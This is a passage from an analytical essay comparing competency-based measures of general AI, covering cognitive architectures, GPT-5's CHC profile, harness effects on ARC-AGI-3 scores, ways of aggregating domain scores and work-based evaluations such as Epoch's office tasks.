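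Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. CHC theory does not require this omission. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same theory to assess how general a model is, but includes sensory and motor abilities and concludes that systems without them fall short of the full human range. If movement were an eleventh domain and GPT-5 scored zero on it, its total would drop from 57 to 52 per cent. A system with no body could score 100 per cent on the existing domains and still be unable to attempt the 2009 workshop's coffee test. That matters less to Hendrycks and colleagues than it would to the workshop, because they say they are not measuring economic value.

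Neither list makes creativity a separate area. Burnell and colleagues explain that a creative result must be both new and good, and that people disagree about what is good, especially when it is new. They would rather test processes that contribute to creativity, such as producing many different ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues include such items, for example "List as many uses of a pencil as possible", but count them as fluency in retrieving memories. GPT-5 got four points out of six for that fluency.

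*AGC-Bench* (2026), by contrast, measures creativity separately, across six domains. Earlier benchmarks each covered one kind of creativity with their own prompts and scoring, so researchers could not combine the results into a profile. On the classic tests of producing varied ideas, most earlier studies found that leading models equal or exceed the average person but fall short of the most creative people. Creativity may therefore be a moderate strength of language models, though it is rare among the architectures. Neither of the two main lists would show this strength.

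Abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in AI models, and the pattern among models changes quickly. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that a single underlying dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and 2024, so a model that did well on one benchmark nearly always did well on the others. The figure fell to 64 per cent after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, so a high score in one domain is now a weaker guide to the rest. The paper also argues that a CHC-based score describes performance on the tests themselves, and that predicting behaviour elsewhere requires separate evidence. In one comparison, language models ranked differently on tests designed for people than they did when ranked by their behaviour on matching tasks.

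### Architectures and language models side by side

With those cautions, the profile of the 84 architectures and GPT-5's profile look almost like opposites.

| Competency | The 84 architectures (published demonstrations) | GPT-5 (points, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Explicit stores for skills and facts, and sometimes for past events | 0 of 10 for storage, 4 of 10 for retrieval |
| Language | Mostly commands with a limited vocabulary | 10 of 10 for reading and writing |
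| Perception | Many have no vision; most of the rest recognise few kinds of object | 4 of 10 for vision, 6 of 10 for hearing |
| Reasoning | Many methods, under restricted conditions | 7 of 10 |
| Theory of mind | Very few systems | 2 of 2 |
| Movement | Many can reach, few can grasp reliably | Not scored |

Builders of cognitive architectures started with memory and control and found language and perception hard to add. Language models acquired language and knowledge from enormous amounts of text, and their developers then had to work out how to make them remember anything new.

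The difference between the two columns is not meaningful, because one records coverage and the other records proficiency. By the architecture map's standard, GPT-4 would have six grey cells out of ten and GPT-5 would have nine. GPT-5 would therefore look nearly complete, although it has little more than half the points.

A system can also fail a test of an ability it has. Soar's snapshots would in principle let an agent find a grocery list it had once held, but most Soar agents would fail the grocery item because they could not understand the request in ordinary English. Without that understanding, a system that stores everything would score zero, the same as one that stores nothing.

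The profiles also differ in where the evidence comes from. Unlike the grey cells in an architecture's row, GPT-5's points all belong to one product that anyone could question about both poetry and calculus. In that respect, language models have gone much further than the architectures towards combining many abilities in one system.

### Adding memory and control to a language model

If the two kinds of system have opposite strengths, an obvious step is to combine them. The 2023 paper *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA) gives the standard description of how to do this. It divides an agent's memory much as Soar does, into working memory and long-term stores for events, facts and skills. In a repeating decision cycle, the agent can use the language model to suggest and evaluate actions before carrying one out. The model thus handles much of what hand-written rules do in Soar.

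An agent of this kind needs a harness, the software that connects the model to its task. For an agent playing a game, one cycle might go like this:

1. The harness puts the current screen, recent moves and any saved notes into the model's context window, which is the text that the model can take into account at one time.
2. The model reasons about the situation, chooses a move and may write new notes.
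3. The harness makes the move, saves the notes and fetches the next screen.

Sooner or later the context window fills up, and the harness has to discard something or summarise it.

The best recent measurements of how much these arrangements matter come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The agent must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters.

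OpenAI used its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced older material with a summary when space ran out, a step OpenAI calls compaction. With these two changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

The contrast then became much starker with GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, compares two harnesses across six settings for how much the model reasons. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

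| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept and compacted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model keeps only its notes, its score varies by up to 45 points depending on how much it reasons. When it can keep its earlier reasoning, the difference shrinks to about three points. Much of the extra reasoning in the standard harness probably goes into reconstructing what the model had already worked out.

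These results also provide newer evidence on two abilities for which GPT-5 scored poorly, adaptation and speed. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a card-sorting task that requires inferring a hidden rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 mostly requires inferring hidden rules, and Astra, with its reasoning retained, used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Astra was also about 3.7 times faster with the second harness than with the first on games it solved with both. However, these times are for whole games, so they are weak evidence about the quick reactions on which GPT-5 lost most of its speed points.

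ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. Both harnesses also lack parts of CoALA's design, so the comparison measures the value of managing the context well, not of keeping separate stores for facts, events and skills.

### Who gets the credit

Harnesses raise the same question of credit as Rosie's camera software. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, argues that specially engineered harnesses are not useful for measuring progress towards AGI. Leading models with the right handcrafted strategy could solve games that the harness's designers had seen, but the gains did not carry over to unseen games, so the skill in such a system is largely the designer's.

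Some harnesses contain no strategy for the games. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its ordinary products, and neither gives the model any information about puzzles. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 99.95 per cent with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16 per cent on the benchmark's usual terms. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of result for each model, clearly labelled. This seems right, because one score measures what a model can do with minimal help and the other measures what a customer can get from the product.

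ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate, another to fight and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of model and tools. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together, but they would give the human participants the same tools.

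*Gubernaut* (2026) shows another way to assign credit. It describes a software layer that regulates a language-model agent's simulated emotions. The same model goes through the same conversation with the layer on and off, so any difference must come from the layer. The paper goes through DeepMind's ten faculties and separates those that the layer measurably affects from those that the agent inherits from its language model, such as reasoning and problem solving. In social cognition, the agent reacted less strongly to provocation in 15 of 16 comparisons, although the paper has no human baseline for this. Similar on-and-off tests could have let the architecture surveys separate Soar's contribution from that of Rosie's camera software.

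### Whether notes, long contexts and search count as memory

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated that developers would work around the zero in long-term storage, and they call these workarounds "capability contortions". A long context window lets a model work with a whole codebase, but it is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and is not enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The other workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the context. They think this hides the fact that the model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting record of its own experiences that it can update. As a remedy, they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned.

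Khoja and Hiscott agree, and think storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering should close the others. Khoja still gave a 50 per cent chance that a publicly released model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and a later note on their essay says that newer models have made Khoja more confident in that forecast. In *Continual Learning*, chrhenning gives the example of a household robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week because the information is lost when its context overflows.

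The experiments on ARC-AGI-3 support the opposite view, at least over short periods. The weights of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed fixed between moves, yet both models learned unfamiliar games far better once the harness stopped discarding their thoughts. Compaction summarizes thoughts that no longer fit in the context. The principle Burnell and colleagues use also supports this view, because they judge a system by what it can do, regardless of the mechanism. But they note that if a test is meant to measure memory for historical events and the system looks them up online, the test measures only its ability to search.

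Storing information outside a model's weights does not by itself disqualify it as memory. Soar's semantic and episodic memories are separate stores that the agent searches with a cue, and they are widely accepted as memory. It seems more useful to ask whose experience the store contains. An encyclopaedia article about Napoleon is somebody else's knowledge, but a robot's own log of watering the plants records what happened to it, and would address chrhenning's complaint. A system could also use such a log to pass several of Hendrycks and colleagues' own items, just as it could use a saved file to remember a grocery list.

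Other items are harder to pass with notes. One requires a system to apply a user's preferences over time without a reminder. Suppose a user says in March that she never takes calls on Fridays, and in June asks the agent to find a time for a meeting. The note helps only if the agent looks for it, and nothing in the June request mentions Fridays or preferences. The agent also has to discard outdated information. If the user changed her mind in May, an archive that keeps everything will contain both instructions, which is why Burnell and colleagues list forgetting as an ability. Compaction also removes old material, but it may remove a detail the agent needs three months later.

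Learning may be a bigger problem than memory. Burnell and colleagues distinguish learning, which acquires knowledge or skill, from memory, which keeps it. An agent could have a complete record of its work on a hundred balance sheets and still be no better at the next one. Soar avoids this through chunking, because it can apply a learned rule without consulting a record. A language-model agent can save a procedure as a note or a program, as Astra did with its maze solver, but it has to find the procedure again and recognise that it applies.

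The game results cannot settle these points because the notes last for only one game in ARC Prize's standard harness. A better test would give one agent many unrelated jobs over several months, with preferences that change along the way, and then check what it remembers, what it has rightly discarded and whether it has improved. The older architectures would have no obvious advantage, because their episodic memories are also unproven over periods that long.

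## What an uneven profile implies about progress toward general AI

GPT-5's scores range from zero in long-term storage to 100 per cent in mathematics, and the map of 84 architectures has crowded columns next to nearly empty ones. These patterns alone are not enough to show that a heavily studied ability is well advanced, that a system is good at whatever it has once demonstrated, or how far a system is from AGI.

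### From research effort to progress

Most of the work on cognitive architectures went into memory, learning, action selection and reasoning. A topic can attract a lot of work because it is easy. For example, at least six architectures attempted the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that suits any program that searches through possible moves.

A topic can also be fashionable. Once a field shares a popular benchmark, a better score on it is easy to publish and compare. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) builds on earlier criticism of "SOTA-chasing", or competing for the best benchmark score, and of research approaches becoming more alike. Fifty groups applying the same method to the same benchmark may learn little more than five would, even if each group publishes a paper.

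Or people may keep working on the topic because it is hard and nobody has solved it. Robot builders have worked on grasping for decades, yet the architectures in the survey could still handle only a small range of objects.

A count of projects looks much the same whether an ability is easy, fashionable or hard. Test results over time would distinguish the three. Scores for an easy ability rise quickly and stay high on a new test, while scores for a fashionable one may rise on the popular benchmark and drop on the new test. Scores for a hard ability barely move despite all the work. The architectures were never given a common test, so their map cannot show which explanation applies to each column.

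Language models provide a partial check on which abilities are difficult to build. They do comparatively well at theory of mind and creativity, which were rare among the architectures, but GPT-5 failed at storing new memories, which many architectures could do. The amount of work on an ability in one research tradition was therefore a poor guide to how difficult it would be in another. An empty column may likewise mean either a dead end or an ability that nobody has seriously tried to build.

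### From coverage to proficiency

Adams and colleagues offered rough thresholds for progress across 14 competency areas. If a system performed well in 25 per cent of the areas (four), its creators could reasonably claim "interesting AGI progress". At 50 per cent (seven) they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent (thirteen) they could say they were "almost there". The system would have to do well on varied measures and in several of the workshop's scenarios, such as the preschool and the coffee test. Adams and colleagues called this a qualitative assessment rather than a rigorous measure of the percentage of progress towards the goal.

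Much depends on the pass mark for "performed well", which we can illustrate by using GPT-5's ten domain scores in place of the 14 areas.

| Score a domain needs in order to count | GPT-5's domains that count | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | 9 of 10 | "Almost there" |
| At least 50 | 5 of 10 | Very substantial progress |
| At least 90 | 3 of 10 | Interesting progress |
| 100 | 2 of 10 | None |

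The top row measures coverage, as the grey cells of the architecture map do, while the bottom row requires the full standard of a well-educated adult. Depending on the row used, the same system can be rated "almost there" or below the lowest threshold. Only the lower rows are close to what Adams and colleagues intended, and even those use a different list and no scenarios.

Counting areas also ignores which ones are missing. A robot lacking only memory and a robot lacking only quantitative skills would each have 13 of the 14 areas, but the one without memory would be far less useful in a stranger's kitchen.

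### From a profile to a distance

Saying how far a system is from AGI requires turning its profile into a single number. Hendrycks and colleagues weight each domain equally and add up the points. GPT-5's domain scores, in percentages, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The usual ways of combining these scores give very different results.

| Method | Formula | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10 | 57 |
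| Minimum | the lowest score | 0 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10) | 0 |
| Geometric mean, with the zero replaced by 1 | the same | about 39 |

In the arithmetic mean, a gain of ten points in mathematics offsets a loss of ten points in hearing. The minimum depends only on the lowest score. The geometric mean lies between the two and penalises imbalance. For example, scores of 90 and 10 have the same arithmetic mean as scores of 50 and 50, but their geometric mean is 30 rather than 50. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

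Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one of these methods by combining many of them. The generalised mean of the ten scores is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

The exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the stricter geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the still stricter harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest individual score. Fourati calculates Mₚ for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, so a system gets a high score only if it does well under both lenient and strict rules. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

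Fourati used an earlier set of GPT-5 scores, which totalled 58. They give 58 when p is 1, 50 when p is 0.5, 16 when p is 0, and almost zero when p is negative. The result at p = 0 is a geometric mean, which would be zero if any score were zero, but Fourati replaces each zero with a floor equivalent here to a millionth of full marks.

The result depends heavily on the size of that floor. With the current scores, which total 57, GPT-5 gets about 23 per cent on this measure. Counting the zero as 1 per cent would raise that to about 36, even though nobody grading a model by hand could reliably tell a storage ability of zero from one of 1 per cent.

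Fourati also considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for storage and is otherwise the same. With the current scores, its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, to 60, but its coherence score would rise from about 23 to about 54. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in storage would have an arithmetic mean of 90 but a coherence score of only about 38, well below that of the improved GPT-5. Some people might accept this ranking because they think a mind without lasting memory is hardly a mind. But a system whose only zero was for speed would also score 38, and ranking it below the improved GPT-5 is much harder to defend.

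Fourati defends the measure on the grounds that it comes closer than the arithmetic mean to scores on difficult reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. But percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, so two near matches are weak support. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence, and recommends reporting average and coherence-based scores together. That is sensible, because readers can at least tell from a large gap between them that the average obscures an uneven profile.

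None of these numbers measures the time or work still needed. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but storage contributed nothing to the increase. A straight line from 2023 through 2025 would reach 100 in about 2028, but it can't be used to predict when storage will start to contribute.

### Whether the weakest ability limits the whole

The case for taking a system's weakest ability seriously is that abilities depend on one another. Fourati points out that people's reasoning relies on working memory and that the weakest component of a complex engineered system can limit the whole system. Burnell and colleagues make the more modest claim that a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can.

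An AI assistant that manages a building's repairs for a year may reason very well about leaks and budgets, but if it cannot remember which contractor damaged the roof in March, it may hire the same one in October. Better reasoning would not do much to prevent that mistake.

The best reply is that many tasks do not need every ability, so a weakness may rule out some activities without affecting others. Translating a letter, for example, does not require remembering last month. A blind person lacks much of what the visual domain tests but still has general intelligence.

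The minimum also depends on how abilities are grouped into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues score storage and retrieval separately, but Reynolds (2025) notes in *From Checklists to Clusters* that CHC theory has a single broad factor for both. Merging them would give GPT-5 four points out of 20, or 20 per cent. With nine equally weighted domains, its minimum would rise from 0 to 20 and its geometric mean from 0 to about 54, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 61. The minimum and geometric mean are therefore much more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a grouping choice that is independent of GPT-5's performance.

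The claim is easier to defend for individual tasks. The repair assistant is limited by the weakest ability its job requires, and its musical judgement is irrelevant.

### What strengths and tools can make up for

People often compensate for their weaknesses. A doctor with a poor memory can keep careful notes, and a slow reader with good judgement can still run a company. AI systems can compensate too, as GPT-6 Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning. Burnell and colleagues would count what a system does with its built-in tools as part of its ability, although they acknowledge that this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

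Critics reply that some tools only hide a gap, and do so only under favourable conditions. Reynolds proposes a way to find out. Testers run the system with all its tools, then with damaged or reduced tools, and then with none. Two invented systems show the possible results for retrieving facts:

| System | All tools | Reduced tools | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the facts in a long context window | 80% | 45% | 20% |
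| Looks facts up but has also learned how to manage without | 80% | 70% | 65% |

Both systems would get the same score on an ordinary test. The first loses 35 points as soon as its context shrinks, which Reynolds treats as a sign that the tool was substituting for an ability the system lacked. The second loses fewer than 20 points at each step, so Reynolds says its tools compensate.

This test is useful to anyone who expects a tool to break or go out of date. It is less fair when the tool will always be available, as Soar's episodic memory is. The result depends on which parts the tester considers removable.

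### Abilities as a cluster

Reynolds bases this test on a broader theory, which suggests that general intelligence is a "homeostatic property cluster". Philosophers of science use this term for a group of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a biological species, the standard example, share many features because they share ancestors, interbreed and live in similar conditions, even though no single feature may be essential. In Reynolds's theory, general intelligence is made up of abilities and the mechanisms that maintain them. For instance, when stress reduces a person's working memory, the person can compensate by paying attention more selectively or relying on existing knowledge.

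One consequence is that abilities deserve different weights. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn over time, but one that stores nothing cannot. Reynolds suggests starting with weights based partly on how closely each ability relates to *g*, the general factor in human test scores. Reasoning gets 14 per cent, knowledge and mathematics 13 each, working memory and literacy 12 each, vision and hearing 8 each, storage and retrieval 7 each, and speed 6.

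These weights give GPT-5 a score of about 64, seven points more than equal weights do. The increase is awkward for Reynolds, who objected to equal weights mainly because they made a system without storage look too good. The suggested weights count storage even less, probably because weights based on differences between people undervalue an ability that nearly everyone has. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional and would revise them after experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others.

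It also follows that a single test session is not enough. If a model scores 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems tomorrow, the first score measured something temporary. Reynolds proposes three measures of stability, illustrated here with invented results.

| Question | Procedure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the profile keep its shape? | Repeat the tests after a delay or with fewer tools, and correlate the old and new profiles | The correlation r is 0.8, and the index is (1 + r)/2 | 0.90 |
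| Do lessons last? | Teach new items, then retest in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days | The score is 80% at first, then 60%, 40% and 20%, so the system keeps half on average | 0.50 |
| Do further attempts help? | Allow several attempts with minimal feedback | The error rate goes from 80% to 60%, 40%, 50% and 20% | 0.66 |

In the last row, errors fall by three quarters overall, but an eighth of the total change is in the wrong direction, so the result is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66. Reynolds combines the three results with a geometric mean, which here gives 0.67. A system that retained nothing from its lessons would score close to zero, however good its other two results were.

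Reynolds would also report the change in the average score, because a profile can keep its shape while every score falls. If all of a system's scores fell by half, the new profile would still correlate perfectly with the old one.

The strongest objection to the cluster account is that it may describe people but not machines. Human abilities develop together in one brain, under similar schooling, whereas a language model might be reliable at many things without any of them helping the others. The measure of lasting lessons is useful whether or not the theory is right, because anyone who trains an assistant wants to know what it will remember days later.

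### Work and learning as alternative yardsticks

All these approaches start from a list of human abilities, but some researchers would test useful work instead. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. Someone who wants to know whether machines can do people's jobs, which was the workshop's original goal, could test them on those jobs directly.

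François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, would measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. On this view, a program that masters an unfamiliar game in ten attempts is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if they end up playing equally well. Both would get the same competency score if it measured only how well they played at the end.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much the choice of definition matters. It applies different kinds of definition to the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

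| Kind of definition | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place on a scale of depth and breadth of capability | No |
| Human ability profile, such as the CHC-based score | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Economic substitution | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| "AGI" is not a meaningful yes-or-no category | Refuses to answer |

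Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about AI systems alone will not settle the argument, because the definitions measure different things. The verdicts are one person's judgement and rely on sources from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on learning is already less secure. In 2025, the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24 per cent of the private problems, but a year later GPT-6 Astra could learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than the median person.

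Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which is close to the work yardstick. By that standard, Mollick calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts. The definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, so it is much easier to meet than the workshop's goal.

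The best argument for keeping competency lists is that people can't tell from a failed job alone what went wrong. An AI system may write a poor report because it misread a chart, forgot an instruction or could not tell which finding mattered, and each problem needs a different fix. Burnell and colleagues therefore want both ability tests, which can help to explain failures and suggest improvements, and trials in the actual workplace, which are essential before anyone relies on a system there.

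### Theorems and office work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that by late 2026 the model had helped to solve long-open mathematical problems and had scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) describes the October results, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent on the graders' checklists. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported in November that the newer Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

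These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that a system's weakest ability limits everything it does. A mathematician can check a proof line by line whether or not its author can recognise a voice or recall last month's conversation. The models that proved theorems have no published scores on the ten domains, but they did not need a balanced profile to produce those proofs.

The office tasks fit the narrower claim that a task is limited by the weakest ability it needs. One bad part can spoil a piece of work, even when the average score is 82 per cent. If a report had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 82 per cent of the time, the model would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. Epoch's standard may be less strict, and real mistakes are rarely independent, but the calculation shows how a model can do most of a job well and still usually fail to produce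 work that an employer would accept. Strengths can make up for weaknesses only to a point, since exceptional mathematics does not rescue a report with a badly chosen main finding.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Its evidence includes an experiment in which AI agents attempted open-ended research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The experiment predates GPT-6 Astra, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with better models.

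This distinction helps explain why the same models can prove theorems but fall short at office work. A program can check a formal proof and return a definite answer, so a model can keep trying until a proof passes, and developers can train on the same signal. No such program can decide whether a research question is interesting. In Epoch's trial, Hong found that models tended to rely on their first attempts, reuse existing ideas and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This last weakness is especially damaging because a model that cannot recognise the better of two drafts gains little from writing a second.

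Neither competency list includes how easily someone can check a task's result. Proving a theorem and planning a study both require reasoning, knowledge and memory, so a profile of those abilities might predict similar success at both. DeepMind's list comes closer to covering this because its metacognition faculty includes judging one's own work.

The gap in office work may not last. In October, the best average on Epoch's tasks was 65 per cent, and a month later it was 82. Hong and colleagues also report that when their colleague Anson Ho earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. They give reasons to expect ordinary benchmark scores to overstate how much useful work AI can do. Benchmark designers often compare new models with old ones instead of with people and choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test.

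Work tests also have a weakness, because a model's ranking depends on which work is tested. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being poor at software engineering, but on Epoch's tasks it was 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the strongest models to matter most, and left out others such as government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking the leading models, but first place on their test is weak evidence of how well a model would perform across jobs in general.

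A model can lead in one skill and trail in another, even when the two sound closely related. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Epoch's general index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, two points ahead of Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, three points behind Fable 5.1.

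### Whether a profile can predict success

The value of a competency profile depends largely on whether it predicts what a system can do outside the tests. Burnell and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that it does. Epoch's results give a small reason to doubt that overall scores are good predictors, since Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on its general index but 17 points apart on its office tasks. That is only one pair of models, and a detailed profile might have predicted the difference even though the overall score did not.

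A proper study would score many systems on each ability, have experts list the abilities that each of several hundred tasks requires, and then see how well the scores predict success. It could also help decide between the competing views of uneven profiles. Suppose a task needs reasoning and memory equally, and one system scores 70 on both while another scores 100 for reasoning and 40 for memory. The two should do equally well if success depends on the average score, but the first should do better if it depends on the weakest ability. If memory tools compensate for weak memory, the second system should catch up when it has them. On the cluster account, results from repeated sessions should improve the predictions, especially for jobs that last several days. If a short trial of similar work predicted success better than any of these, an employer would have little reason to consult the profile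 except to find out why a system failed.
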